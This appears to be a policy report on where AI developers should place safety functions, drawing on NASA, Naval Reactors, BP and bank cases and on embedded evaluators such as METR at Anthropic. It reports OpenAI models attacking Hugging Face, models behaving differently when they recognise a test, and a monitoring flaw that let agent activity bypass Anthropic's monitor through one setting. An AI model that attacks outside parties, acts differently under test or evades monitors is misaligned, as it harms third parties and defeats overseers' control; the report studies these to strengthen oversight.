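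### Outsiders with desks

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check whether the company monitors it properly. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

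In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, examine their most capable internal models. The companies also shared records of the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they approved what METR disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the arrangement as a pilot.

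In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside assessors who would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

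OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with the terms of METR's earlier review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

| | METR's earlier review for Anthropic | METR inside Anthropic | Four assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal Risk Report only | Similar to that of employees | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
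| Company veto over publication | Yes | No | No |
| Redaction | Any part of the review | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that this happened and whether it mattered | Confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic could block publication entirely | METR published a week after its first assessment period ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | The same | METR takes none; its rule does not cover the other three |

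METR relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a large expense. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Claude. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

None of these assessors can stop a training run or a release. Their power comes from what they can learn and publish, so the rules on redaction matter more for them than for a shipyard inspector who can halt the work.

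### METR's first assessment

An average of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which could make dangerous abilities arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

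They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses it to help define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must get an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed that threshold and it heavily redacts the Risk Report. Anthropic's own judgment therefore determines whether outsiders have to check its work.

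In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider who had read only the public version could not have found this discrepancy.

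METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public still could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

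Under the terms of the earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could redact anything or block publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the Risk Report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but the company will probably want to keep more of it confidential.

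Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argued that it was too early to talk confidently about "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may just teach models to do well on the available tests. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means. Other researchers need to see the evidence when experts disagree about how to interpret it.

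### Growing close to the host

A month before METR's access became public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He wrote that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only as much authority as Anthropic chose to give it.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have a conflict of interest.

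Anthropic applies a similar test to the formal outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not live with, be related to or be in a romantic relationship with anyone there. But the policy does not cover friendships, and it sets no waiting period before a reviewer can take a job at Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction. It also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they were partly proposing limits on their own future careers. This makes the advice more credible, although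 not every author endorsed every claim.

Another danger is that residents depend on their hosts to explain the data and may come to share their hosts' view of what is normal. Naval Reactors reduces this risk in its shipyards by bringing field representatives back to headquarters after a limited time. METR could rotate its staff too, though each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. METR employs the assessors and Anthropic does not set their pay, which is an important protection that Boeing's representatives have never had.

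The November reports are evidence against capture so far. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own threshold and noted the redactions at the top of its assessment. But METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, so their relationship has not yet been tested by a finding that could force Anthropic to give up a model.

METR refuses Anthropic's money but still depends on the company for the access it needs to do this work. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have a legal right to enter a bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A fixed term that Anthropic could not cut short would make it safer for METR to publish something Anthropic strongly disliked.

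## What the cases share and where they differ

METR's staff can publish what they find at Anthropic but cannot stop a training run. Other safety staff had the power to refuse but knew too little to use it well. Because authority and knowledge do not always go together, the table compares the cases part by part. The rows on nuclear operators and airlines mainly describe what rules and guidance require or recommend.

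| Safety staff | Who appointed them | Who paid | What they could see | Own expertise | What they could stop | Risk owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors field representatives | Headquarters | Headquarters | Shipyard work on any shift | High | Unsafe work, at once | The director | No reported reactor accident by 2003 |
| NASA safety staff, 2003 | NASA centers and headquarters | Mostly the Shuttle program | The program's data | Too little to test that data | A launch, by refusing to sign | Shuttle program manager | Columbia lost, 7 dead |
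| Nimrod safety manager, 2004 | The project team | The project team | The whole safety case | Junior, with little support | Nothing without the team leader | Team leader | XV230 lost, 14 dead |
| Military Aviation Authority | The ministry | The ministry | Audits, and more reports than it could analyze | Its own auditors, but too few | Military flying | Duty holders | Outside auditors judged it effective; effect on accidents unclear |
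| Texas City safety staff, 2005 | The refinery | The refinery | The plant's real condition | Good on site, weak at the center | Nothing without the managers | Refinery manager and executives above | Explosion, 15 dead |
| UK nuclear internal regulators | The operator | The operator | Any place, person or record | Specialists and trained inspectors | A restart, if the operator requires their agreement | Site managers | Little public evidence |
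| Airline safety managers | The airline | The airline | Pilots' reports and flight data | Hazard analysis | Nothing | Department heads, then the chief executive | Hard to separate from other changes |
| Boeing's representatives, before 2019 | Boeing | Boeing | The aircraft's design | High | An approval, by refusing it | Boeing, with the FAA | Two crashes, 346 dead |
| OpenAI safety staff, since July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Models in development | Specialists in testing and safeguards | A frontier training run, by the head of safety's veto | Company leadership | One model shelved; too early to judge |
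| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR | Mainly METR's donors | Much of what employees see | High | Nothing, but they can publish | Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer | Questioned Anthropic's account of a threshold |

The disasters don't differ from the other cases in any single column of the table. Naval Reactors has the best record, although its director is responsible both for delivering the reactors and for their risks. Its field representatives can see the work, understand it and stop it. NASA's safety staff had sign-off authority but lacked the means to check what they were signing. Texas City's safety staff understood the danger but could not shut the unit down. Boeing's representatives formally had all three abilities, but they had to use them against managers who influenced their careers.

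### Money, merged jobs and distance

Delivery managers could weaken safety staff without cutting any posts, because they often paid for the work. The Shuttle program decided how much safety analysis to buy, and QinetiQ hoped for more business from the Nimrod team it was supposed to challenge. The Military Aviation Authority is an exception. The Ministry of Defence sets its budget, but the authority has still halted flying at an air force unit, whose commander doesn't control that budget. This suggests that a safety body can share an employer with the people it checks, provided those people cannot cut its funds.

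Leaders usually merged safety and delivery jobs when they wanted to save money or time. The ministry let the Nimrod's team leader act as his own project engineer during a cost-cutting drive, and BP saved money by breaking up Amoco's central safety organization. OpenAI's stated reason was speed. Naval Reactors is the main exception, because it combined the jobs by design. Very small organizations are also an exception, because they may have too few qualified people to separate the jobs.

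Central offices often knew less than the people at the sites. BP's directors read reports that no longer showed each refinery separately, and the FAA heard from Boeing's representatives mostly through Boeing's managers. But BP's refining executives knew about the deaths and budget cuts at Texas City and chose not to intervene further, so better reports to them might not have changed anything.

Naval Reactors reduced the distance between central oversight and the work by placing its own staff in the shipyards. BP did something similar after 2010, though its other changes make the effect hard to judge. Working close to the job was not enough by itself. NASA's "trusted agents" worked on the projects they helped to check, but they still had project deadlines to meet. A Naval Reactors representative, by contrast, depends on headquarters for her next job, so she can displease the shipyard without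 damaging her career.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company has 100 hazards that someone should report. Embedded staff notice 80 of them because they see the work every day, but report only 40 because their manager has a deadline and writes their performance reviews. A central office notices only 50 but reports 45.

If the two groups' misses are unrelated, the embedded staff fail to report 60 of 100 hazards, and the office fails to report 55 percent of those 60. That leaves 33 hazards unreported, while the other 67 reach someone who can act.

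| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Hazards noticed | Share reported | Hazards reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff alone | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Central office alone | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Both, with unrelated misses | – | – | 67 |
| Both, but the office hears only what embedded staff report | – | – | 40 |
| Specialists in the team who answer to the office | 80 | 90% | 72 |

If the office learns about hazards only from the embedded staff's reports, the company gains nothing from it, even though an organization chart would still show two checks. The two groups can also find the same hazards independently. If the office happens to catch every hazard that the embedded staff report, the total is only 45.

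Specialists who work in the team but report to the central office do better than both groups together, as long as they still notice at least 75 hazards. They might notice fewer, because colleagues may be more guarded around someone who reports to the central office. Some Boeing employees were reluctant to talk to the company's representatives about compliance for a similar reason.

The model gives a loose handrail and a blocked relief valve equal weight. It leaves out false alarms, which damage a safety office's credibility, and how early anyone notices a hazard. It also assumes that neither group changes its behavior because the other exists. If embedded staff relax because the office is also checking, and notice only 60 hazards, the combined total falls from 67 to about 62.

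The model also leaves out what happens after a hazard is reported. If managers act on half of the reports, only about 34 of the 67 reported hazards get fixed. The safety staff at Texas City had described the danger accurately, so acting on reports would have done more to reduce accidents there than collecting more reports.

### Why independence and involvement conflict

After the loss of Columbia, congressional staff reviewing NASA's reform plans asked Woods how to design a safety organization. He answered that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative. It should challenge senior managers' assumptions, take part in selected everyday decisions, find out how people really do the work, and use what it learns to direct improvements.

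Woods stresses that these requirements conflict. When an office challenges its leaders with unwelcome news, they are tempted to exclude it from decisions, which leaves it less informed. His account also predicts a cycle in which safety staff feel bold enough to delay production just after an accident, but the pressure to deliver takes over again as memories fade. NASA went through this cycle twice.

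His remedy is to give the safety organization a substantial budget to spend on helping the delivery line, so that it can offer more than objections. If it discovers that managers handle unexpected test results badly, for example, it could pay for training and rehearsals.

Woods opposes having a single safety office command everyone else. He compares safety to a fishery that each crew has a reason to overfish, even though they all depend on it. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage such resources well through several overlapping authorities, none of which can simply give orders to the rest. By analogy, a safety office should connect people close to the work with those who have a wider view.

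Woods built this argument from accident reports and from research in other fields. In one study he cites, skilled weather forecasters arrived at work looking for the day's likely trouble and kept time free to pursue small discrepancies, while less skilled ones mostly reacted to other demands. That is a good reason not to fill a safety specialist's week with project tasks. But he did not compare organizations that had the four qualities with ones that lacked them.

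Hopkins puts more weight on central control. *Organising for Safety* extends his argument beyond BP, using case studies from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force to show how decentralized structures let production take precedence over safety. Hopkins, Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo also examined three situations at one oil and gas company where decentralization had contributed to bad outcomes. The second part of that work, *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, proposes a more centralized safety function with greater independence from business pressures. Three bad outcomes at one company show how local control can do harm, but not how often it does.

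In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) warn against controlling work through rules written at headquarters. Such rules cannot anticipate every change in working conditions, so workers either secretly depart from them or follow them when they make no sense. They argue that safety staff should instead stay close to the work and help people adapt safely. Their advice is compatible with Hopkins's view if the center decides who may accept a serious risk and leaves people on site some freedom in how they do each task.

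### When managers listen

Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed research on what shapes a safety professional's work. They sorted safety professionals' dealings with other people into challenge, authority, influence and alliance. They describe a trade-off in reporting lines between freedom to challenge managers and closeness to the work. They add that managers find it harder to disregard advice from someone outside their chain of command.

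A year later the same researchers published *Benefactor or burden* (2018), based on interviews with safety professionals at an energy company. The interviewees thought relationships mattered more than authority. They could force a manager to act by citing the law or company policy, but believed this would make the manager less willing to listen next time. They also said safety was the line managers' responsibility, yet felt a moral duty to decide for themselves what was too dangerous.

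In Australian research described in the Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), managers rated reasoned argument as the most effective way to influence them, and personal appeals and citing the rules as among the least effective. Safety staff did best when they had prepared their case, understood the business and already had good relationships with senior managers. But in a French survey from 2008, 44 percent of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, which limits their chances to persuade managers.

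These studies record what people believe works, not whether anyone avoided an accident, but they suggest why formal power can seem unnecessary for years. A good embedded specialist settles most problems by persuasion, and a veto would only make those discussions more tense. She needs the veto in the rare case where a manager has heard a good argument and still refuses, and by then it is too late to negotiate for one.

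### Reporting lines and measured outcomes

Few researchers have compared reporting lines with results. The most direct comparison comes from the Construction Industry Institute, a group of companies and universities that studied large American building projects around 2000. Mathis's *Making Zero Accidents a Reality* describes the researchers' detailed interviews on 38 projects, which ranged from petrochemical plants to hotel-casinos and were worth between $50 million and $600 million.

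Mathis and Landry's *Improving Safety Management* gives a rate of 1.38 recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers on projects where the safety representative reported to corporate staff. The rate was 2.41, about 75 percent higher, where the representative reported to the project's own managers.

This favors a separate reporting line, but the comparison is weak, as another of the study's results shows. Projects where family members attended safety dinners had an injury rate of 0.18, against 2.35 for the others. The dinners alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Companies that hold them probably take safety seriously in many other ways, and so may companies that send safety staff from head office. The researchers also reported more than 30 findings from a small group of projects, so some could be due to chance. Finally, the study counted injuries, and BP's experience showed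 that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

*Who should manage worker safety to reduce occupational accidents?* (Wiengarten, Durach and colleagues, 2025) used much larger European workplace surveys from 2014 and 2019. Workplaces where the owner managed safety had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for size. Large workplaces did better with a dedicated safety officer, and small ones with an employee representative. The finding about owners gives some support to keeping the job away from the person with the most direct interest in profit, though the study did not compare whom safety managers report to.

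Banks provide better data because they publish accounts and many of them went through the same crisis. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how North American banks organized risk management in 2006 with their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

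The reporting lines were recorded before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But this information was available for only about 85 banks, most of them large, and the paper acknowledges that something else about those banks might explain the result. For example, a cautious board might avoid bad loans and also want the risk officer to report to it directly. Similarly, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) found that among 74 large American banks, those that scored higher in 2006 on an index of the strength and independence of their risk management had lower downside risk during the crisis.

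*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Frank Dobbin and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The researchers followed the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), but no more likely to use the safer, traditional kinds.

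Pernell offers two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence in the booming 1990s and won it back by promising higher returns for a given amount of risk, so some promoted the new derivatives. Other managers may have stopped policing themselves once somebody else had the job. Banks that hired risk officers may also have been the ones already planning to take more risk.

The three bank studies do not directly contradict one another, because Pernell's group examined whether a bank had a risk officer, while the others measured that officer's reporting line or strength. Together they suggest that creating the post does little good, and may do harm, unless the officer is independent and has a clear duty to prevent large losses. But the studies measure losses to banks and their shareholders, and a reporting line that protects a bank's capital might do less to protect people living near a refinery.

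### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators work backward from a disaster, so they know which warnings mattered, unlike the people who received them. Woods told Ohio State News that readers of the Columbia report tend to ask why NASA kept flying with a known problem. That question makes the danger sound more obvious than it was at the time. It also makes NASA look unusually bad, so other organizations may not recognize the same difficulties in themselves.

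Warnings written before the accidents are better evidence than accounts written afterward, because hindsight could not have shaped them. NASA's inspector general criticized the overlapping safety jobs at Johnson Space Center almost two years before Columbia was lost, and inspectors described the strain on the Nimrod force eight years before the fire. But nobody has counted the similar warnings that were not followed by an accident, so it is hard to judge how alarmed a reasonable manager should have been.

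The inquiries also agree partly because they share people and ideas. For example, the Chemical Safety Board took the Columbia inquiry as its model, and the Baker Panel included a former director of Naval Reactors. The inquiries may all be right about independence, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

The organizations rarely changed their structure without changing other things at the same time. The Ministry of Defence created its project teams while it was cutting logistics budgets and merging departments, and BP introduced its stronger central function under a new chief executive who also changed the bonuses. No inquiry could test the effect of the new structure separately from these other changes.

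Investigators who study only organizations that had accidents can also mistake a common structure for a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 refineries let local managers control the safety staff, and ten of the 100 have explosions. If local control makes no difference, about eight of those ten will still have it, and an investigator who visits only the ten may conclude that it causes explosions. The Baker Panel partly avoided this mistake by examining all five of BP's American refineries, which is how it found such different attitudes to safety under one corporate structure.

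## Which safety functions at AI developers need independence

Researchers have proposed where to place many of the safety functions within AI developers, but they have little evidence from AI companies about which arrangements work. Cases from other industries suggest that, as a rough rule, people who make a model safer should work with the people who build it, while people who judge whether it is safe enough should not depend on the builders for their pay, promotion or information.

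The table applies this rule to 13 functions. Its last column is inferred from the cases, and nobody has tested these placements at an AI developer.

| Function | What separating it loses | What embedding it loses | Placement inferred from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Influence over how the company trains its main models | An outside view of whether the training worked | Embedded |
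| Safeguard engineering (building filters and other protections) | Knowledge of the product, and time to change it | Doubt about one's own filters | Embedded |
| Threat modelling (working out how a model could cause serious harm) | Early news of what the model can do | Threats that are inconvenient to include | Shared, with a central office approving the list |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Fast access to new versions, and skill at drawing out their abilities | Willingness to report bad results | Dual reporting, with the central office setting pay |
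| Red-teaming (attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses) | Knowledge of the likely weak points | A fresh approach, and a reason to keep attacking | Embedded early on, independent before release |
| Monitoring models used inside the company | Knowledge of what normal use looks like | Scrutiny of the researchers' own projects | Central, with some engineers from research |
| Writing the safety case | Detailed knowledge of the model | Readiness to conclude that it is unsafe | Embedded |
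| Reviewing the safety case | Some expertise | A real second opinion | Independent |
| Release decision | A decision-maker who answers for the whole result | Protection from the deadline | Senior managers, within limits they cannot relax alone |
| Stop authority | Speed | Willingness to use it | Many people can pause work, but restarting needs independent agreement |
| Incident investigation | Technical knowledge | Candor about the team's own mistakes | Independent leader, with engineers from the team |
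| Staff concerns | Quick, informal fixes | Safety from retaliation | The manager or an independent contact, as the employee chooses |
| Internal audit | Familiarity with the work | Its purpose | Independent, reporting to the board |

### Building and testing

A separate alignment team could invent a better training method and have no way to get it into the next model. Schuett's paper on the three lines model makes research leads responsible for identifying and reducing the risks of their own projects, for example by retraining a model or restricting who can use it. He advises against also asking technical safety teams to monitor and challenge the researchers, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He would generally give that job to a risk management team. This keeps the roles clear, but a risk team without technical specialists could be unable to test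 the researchers' analysis, just as NASA's safety staff could not test the shuttle program's analysis before the loss of Columbia.

Testing a model requires more independence from its developers than training it does. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) notes that the people who develop a model often run the tests during its training. They want to finish quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realizing it. A separate team may later test the finished model with prompts the developers have not seen. Schuett also proposes that internal auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. He suggests they could hire outside red teams to look for weaknesses in the company's security.

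### Monitoring models inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally, often before anyone outside the company sees them. Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, so governments and the public generally know little about internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). If the only people monitoring these models are the researchers who use them, there may be no one else to notice a problem.

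*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies. A team of technical and governance staff would supervise internal use of AI systems and report on it. A separate board, perhaps made up of outside experts, would read the reports and make the final decisions.

People can improve a monitoring system by trying to defeat it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The system monitored only activity labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent's activity could bypass it if a single setting was changed. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The METR employee was independent of Anthropic,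 but could find the flaw only because Anthropic gave them inside access to the system.

### Safety cases, releases and stopping

The team that builds a model knows enough to write its safety case, but it also wants the model to be approved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different parts of the company write the case, review it and try to refute it, and that senior leaders then make the decision. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to find reviewers who are both independent and expert. Members of an ethics board are further from the project than an internal safety team, but they may have less time and less practical knowledge of the models.

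Outside reviewers can challenge the assumptions behind a developer's safety case. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, without anyone having to hide anything. This accident does not show that Gemini was dangerous, but it does show that a single change can cause severe harm after passing ordinary checks.

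The reviewers also recommend that anyone checking a safety case work out independently how the model could cause harm, then compare the result with the developer's list. This would let the builders do most of the threat modelling without leaving the final judgment to them.

The cases suggest that reviewers should not make the release decision, for the same reason that some banks let risk officers veto loans but not approve them. An AI developer could apply NASA's current rule on risks to human life to its thresholds for dangerous abilities. Managers would decide on releases, but they could not exceed a threshold unless the technical authority agreed.

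Naval Reactors is the best model for stop authority. A field representative there can shut down a training reactor, but only the director can let it restart. Charnock and colleagues recommend a weaker power for outside assessors. Assessors would take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board, which could then stop the work.

### Incidents and staff concerns

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. An independent investigator who has to negotiate access after an incident will probably learn less than one who already has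 it, so Charnock and colleagues want assessors in place beforehand.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors act as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer could tell the auditors about a dangerous model without going through the manager who wants to release it, and without sending secrets outside the company.

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the letter cannot show how common the fear is. But even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who do not know them may decide it is safer not to speak.

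### How internal audit could work

Most outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. In a paper published in *Risk Analysis*, Schuett proposes that auditors look for missing or unreliable tests, check security, and find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework or merely tick boxes.

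*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical choices and distinguishes three kinds of audit.

| Audit | Example question | How quickly the findings go out of date | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | Fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards | Theft of the model |
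| System | Would staff detect misuse and contain it? | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Whether the technical protections work |

Gomez and colleagues warn companies against doing only governance audits, which may be tempting because they are the cheapest and least disruptive. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents, but it had not fixed known flaws that attackers then used.

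A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can examine confidential information without sending it outside the company, but the public may not believe them. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favor a combination in which the company's head of audit controls the plan and brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can also change. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced audit to a shared arrangement and then to a largely in-house team.

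Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit of model tests would miss about two in three releases. They recommend annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for risks that change quickly. After an unexpected event, auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Software could continuously check items such as logs. Their sample plan allows 100 days to audit tests for dangerous hacking ability, 100 for filters that block harmful output, and 80 for incident response.

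The value of an audit also depends on what the auditors can see. Auditors who see only policies and written procedures can judge whether a safeguard looks well designed, but they need interviews, incident records and technical material such as system logs to find out whether it works. Some audits also require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would be especially dangerous to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting this risk with secure rooms, time limits and close monitoring of the auditors' sessions. Auditors who still cannot see enough should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

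Both papers acknowledge that audits take up the time of busy safety and engineering staff. Schuett thinks auditors who found serious flaws in a company's tests could delay a release by weeks or months, though he argues this might be in the company's interest. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so he proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

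AI companies have so far promised little independence for their safety functions. Of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Microsoft's scored highest on committing to an independent internal audit, at 50 percent.

### One release under three structures

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its standard test gives the model an hour to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, and the model fails. When a tester lets the model run overnight, it gets in.

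In the first structure, all safety staff work for the product leader. In the second, a central safety office does all the safety work, including building the filters. In the third, the company splits the functions roughly as in the table of 13 placements.

| Step | All embedded | All central | Split by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester runs the overnight test | The team knows in week 1. Its leader decides whether the result counts. He may call the test unrealistic and tell nobody else. | The office gets the model, and learns of the danger, in week 5. The head of safety decides what to do. It may be too late to retrain the model. | The team and the central office both know in week 1. The office decides whether the result counts. Colleagues may become guarded around the tester. |
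| Engineers build a filter | The team knows the product and decides when the filter is good enough. It may choose the cheapest one that passes its own test. | The office decides on the design but knows less about the product. Its filter may block the hospital's own security staff. | The team builds the filter and independent red-teamers attack it. The office decides whether it passes. The argument may cost a week. |
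| Someone checks the safety case | The team writes and approves it. Nobody else examines the evidence. | The office writes and approves it. It may overlook faults in its own filter. | The team writes it, and reviewers who did not work on the model decide whether it holds. They may miss a technical error. |
| The company decides on release | The product leader knows most and decides. He may release the model to meet the deadline. | The head of safety knows the risks and decides. She may undervalue the product, or the chief executive may overrule her. | The chief executive reads the case and the review, then decides. He needs the technical authority's agreement to exceed a safety limit, and may press it to reinterpret the limit. |
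| A user gets past the filter | The team investigates itself, and its leader decides what to report. He may blame the user. | The office investigates its own filter and decides what to report. It may protect its reputation. | An independent investigator finds out what happened, and the board decides what must change. Each group may blame the other. |

The all-central office is independent of the product team but not of its own work. If the office builds the filter, someone else needs to check it, just as if the product team had built it.

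The split structure has more chances to catch the fault, but it needs more people and more handovers. It would fail if the central office set the tester's pay but was too busy to read her results. An overnight test can reveal this danger clearly, but any of the three structures would have more trouble with a model that became slightly less reliable with each update.

### Whether a separate review is practical

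Separate safety reviews may be able to keep up with AI companies' release schedules, although a common objection is that they cannot. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Three full-time reviewers could do the same work, about four months for one person, in roughly six weeks. They would have to start when the team starts preparing the model, not when it finishes. Later reviews could be faster if they concentrated on what had changed since the previous model. If a review still does not fit, the company has to delay the release or release a model that nobody independent has checked, and the product leader should not make that choice alone.

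The people best able to judge a model are often the ones who build it, but a reviewer only needs to be independent of the model under review. An AI developer could borrow researchers from another project, much as British nuclear operators do for peer review, as long as the project they review has no influence over their pay. This would work less well at a small company, or where everyone's bonus depended on the same release.

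A separate team can also be easy to ignore or close. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that senior managers can disband an internal board and that it cannot enforce its decisions. OpenAI closed three separate teams in under two years. It disputes a report, covered by Constantin, about a fourth team. Embedding safety staff in product teams does not solve this problem, because a product leader can reassign one safety engineer without anyone outside the team noticing. Microsoft also cut a team that worked alongside its product designers.

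The cases suggest two protections. A release should require the reviewers' signature, so that it cannot go ahead if managers forget to consult them. Any plan to close the review team or remove its head should also require the board's approval, after someone has assessed the effect on safety. British nuclear operators already have to make such an assessment before they reorganize.

### Independence from outside the company

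A deeper objection is that no employee is independent of the company. If a developer is racing a competitor, its head of safety, auditors and directors may lose money when a release is delayed. Schuett argues that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework", and he expects governments will eventually need to regulate them.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders assess whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to work at developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. As the system matures, assessors would report especially serious concerns to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

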